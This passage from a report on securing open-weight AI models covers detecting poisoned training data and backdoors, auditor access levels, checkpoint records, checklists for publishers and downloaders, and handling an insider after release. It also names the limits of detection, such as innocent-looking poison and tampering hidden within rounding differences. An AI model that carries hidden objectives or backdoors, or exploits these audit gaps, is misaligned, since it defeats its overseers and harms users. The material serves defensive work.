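In the Qwen experiment, examining the training data worked better than questioning the model. The researchers had another model rate 100 random conversations from each training mix for signs of danger. When 12.5% of the mix was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. The two samples would have contained about 12 and three poisoned conversations, so the rater probably missed more than half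 of them, but finding even one is enough to start an investigation. Poisoned data that looks innocent, as in the Phantom Transfer experiments, could still go undetected.

An exercise at Anthropic also supports giving auditors access to data. Four teams looked for an objective that colleagues had trained into a model. Three teams had access to the model and its data, and they found the objective with the help of a small set of revealing training documents. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

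| Access | What an auditor can add | What can still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Tests for obvious bias and known triggers | Narrow loyalties and unknown triggers |
| Weights | Searches for signs of a loyalty inside the model | Anything the current tools cannot interpret |
| Checkpoints and training logs | The point at which a behaviour appeared; unexplained restarts or changes of data | Poison in data that the logs list as normal |
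| Training data and code | Searches for poisoned examples and altered rewards | Poison that looks harmless |
| Enough computing power to repeat parts of training | Checks that the records really lead to these weights | Changes small enough to look like rounding differences |

Banerjee and Aarne recommend running automated tests on every checkpoint, including tests that look inside the model, and keeping a signed record of each checkpoint's data sources, settings and results. If someone later discovers a backdoor's trigger, investigators can use the record to quickly find when the backdoor entered. With 256 checkpoints, they can test the middle one, discard the half that cannot contain the change, and repeat. Eight tests are enough if the backdoor persisted after it appeared.

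Repeating parts of the training can expose a false record. Suppose the developer publishes the hashes of 201 checkpoints, and an outside auditor repeats ten of the 200 stretches between them, chosen at random. If an insider tampered with just one stretch, the auditor has a 5% chance of choosing it. It is better to repeat the last stages in full, because they use much less data and little training follows them that could undo an attack. The auditor should start with merging and compression, because a merge like the K2 team's could be repeated in minutes.

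The repeated stretch will rarely match exactly, so the auditor has to allow for small differences. A few poisoned examples can go undetected within that allowance. Liu and Tsai found a similar problem with compression. When honest machines gave slightly different results, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could go unnoticed.

In 2023 Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way for developers to prove what data they had trained a model on. The developer hands over the data, code and checkpoints. A checker repeats parts of the training run and tests whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data it should have just seen, since models briefly overfit to recent examples. The researchers tried the method on small language models. It can reveal large gaps in a training record, but it would probably miss a few hundred poisoned documents. Banerjee and Aarne want more research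 on training runs that outsiders can repeat exactly. For now, no developer can prove to an outsider that a large model's training data contained nothing beyond a given list.

### A checklist for the publisher

1. Choose the final checkpoint, record its hash where the training team cannot edit it, and sign it immediately.
2. Give auditors the training data, checkpoints and logs as well as the model. They should not report to the head of the training run.
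3. Have a second team repeat the merging and compression on separate machines and compare the results.
4. Require two people from different teams to approve the release. Neither should be able to overrule the other, and no executive should be able to waive the rule.
5. Confirm that the auditors tested the same files that the company is about to publish. A late fix means new tests.
6. Publish the weights in a format that cannot run code, with one signed manifest for all the files.
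7. State the expected signing identity on the company's own website, so that someone who takes over the download page cannot change both.
8. Release official compressed copies with full instructions for reproducing them.
9. Name the base model and its hash, and state which stages of training have complete records.
10. Before the release, set up a page and a mailing list for security warnings.

Items 1, 4, 6, 7 and 10 cost little, and a small open project with at least two maintainers can manage them. Independent audits and repeated training cost much more. A small project could instead publish its data and checkpoints and ask outsiders to examine them, which the K2 team's openness makes possible for its models.

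### A checklist for the downloader

1. Find the model's exact name, current version and signing identity on the publisher's website.
2. Download it to a machine that holds no passwords or keys. Verify the signature, and reject files that the manifest does not list.
3. Use the publisher's compressed copy, or make one from the signed weights. Avoid copies from strangers who do not explain how they made them.
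4. Record the hash of every file and the names of all the systems that use the model.
5. Check the hashes again just before loading the model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating this check periodically while a model is in service.
6. Test the model on your own work, including prompts that contain your organisation's name and code, because a trigger might depend on them.
7. Give the model only the access it needs. For important decisions, compare its answers with those of a model from a different developer.
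8. Join the publisher's warning list.

A hobbyist who uses a model to summarise recipes can stop after the third step, but a bank that lets a model edit its software needs to complete all eight.

### When the publisher discovers an insider after release

The publisher should first cut off the insider's access and save the logs. It then needs to work out what that person could have changed and since when. An insider's own account is unreliable, so every model the person could have affected is suspect until someone has checked it. Collin reviewed Tan's work on xz commit by commit, and a model publisher can review an insider's changes to data, reward code and checkpoints in the same way.

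Users need a warning before this review is complete. On the first day, the publisher can issue a signed notice listing the hashes of the suspect files, the dates of the insider's access and its findings so far. Cancelling the signing key is not a substitute, because the key may have signed clean models too. Sharif's draft provides for notices about compromised keys, but when a bad model was signed with an uncompromised key, users need a notice about the model itself.

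The publisher should block new downloads but leave the page up with the warning on it. Deleting the page would leave existing users with no explanation. Researchers will also need copies of the suspect files. Hugging Face and similar sites can help find models that name the suspect model as their base, and the publisher can contact the makers of the most popular ones. Some makers will not have recorded their base model, which is a good argument for the second maturity level.

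If investigators find a backdoor's trigger, publishing it lets users test their models but also lets anyone exploit the copies still in use. The publisher could give the trigger to the largest users and the download sites first, then publish it a few days later. A longer delay would be hard to justify, since the insider may already have shared the trigger.

The publisher should retrain from the last checkpoint saved before the insider had access and release the result under a new version number, because further training on clean data does not reliably repair the model. If the insider had access from the start, the publisher may have to retrain from scratch.

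Downloaders should meanwhile switch to a different developer's model. If they cannot, they should remove the suspect model's access to passwords, networks and code, and have a person check its work. They also need to review what it has already produced. A programming model may have written flaws into software, and deleting the model will not remove them. Downloaders can use the list of systems from step 4 to see where to look.
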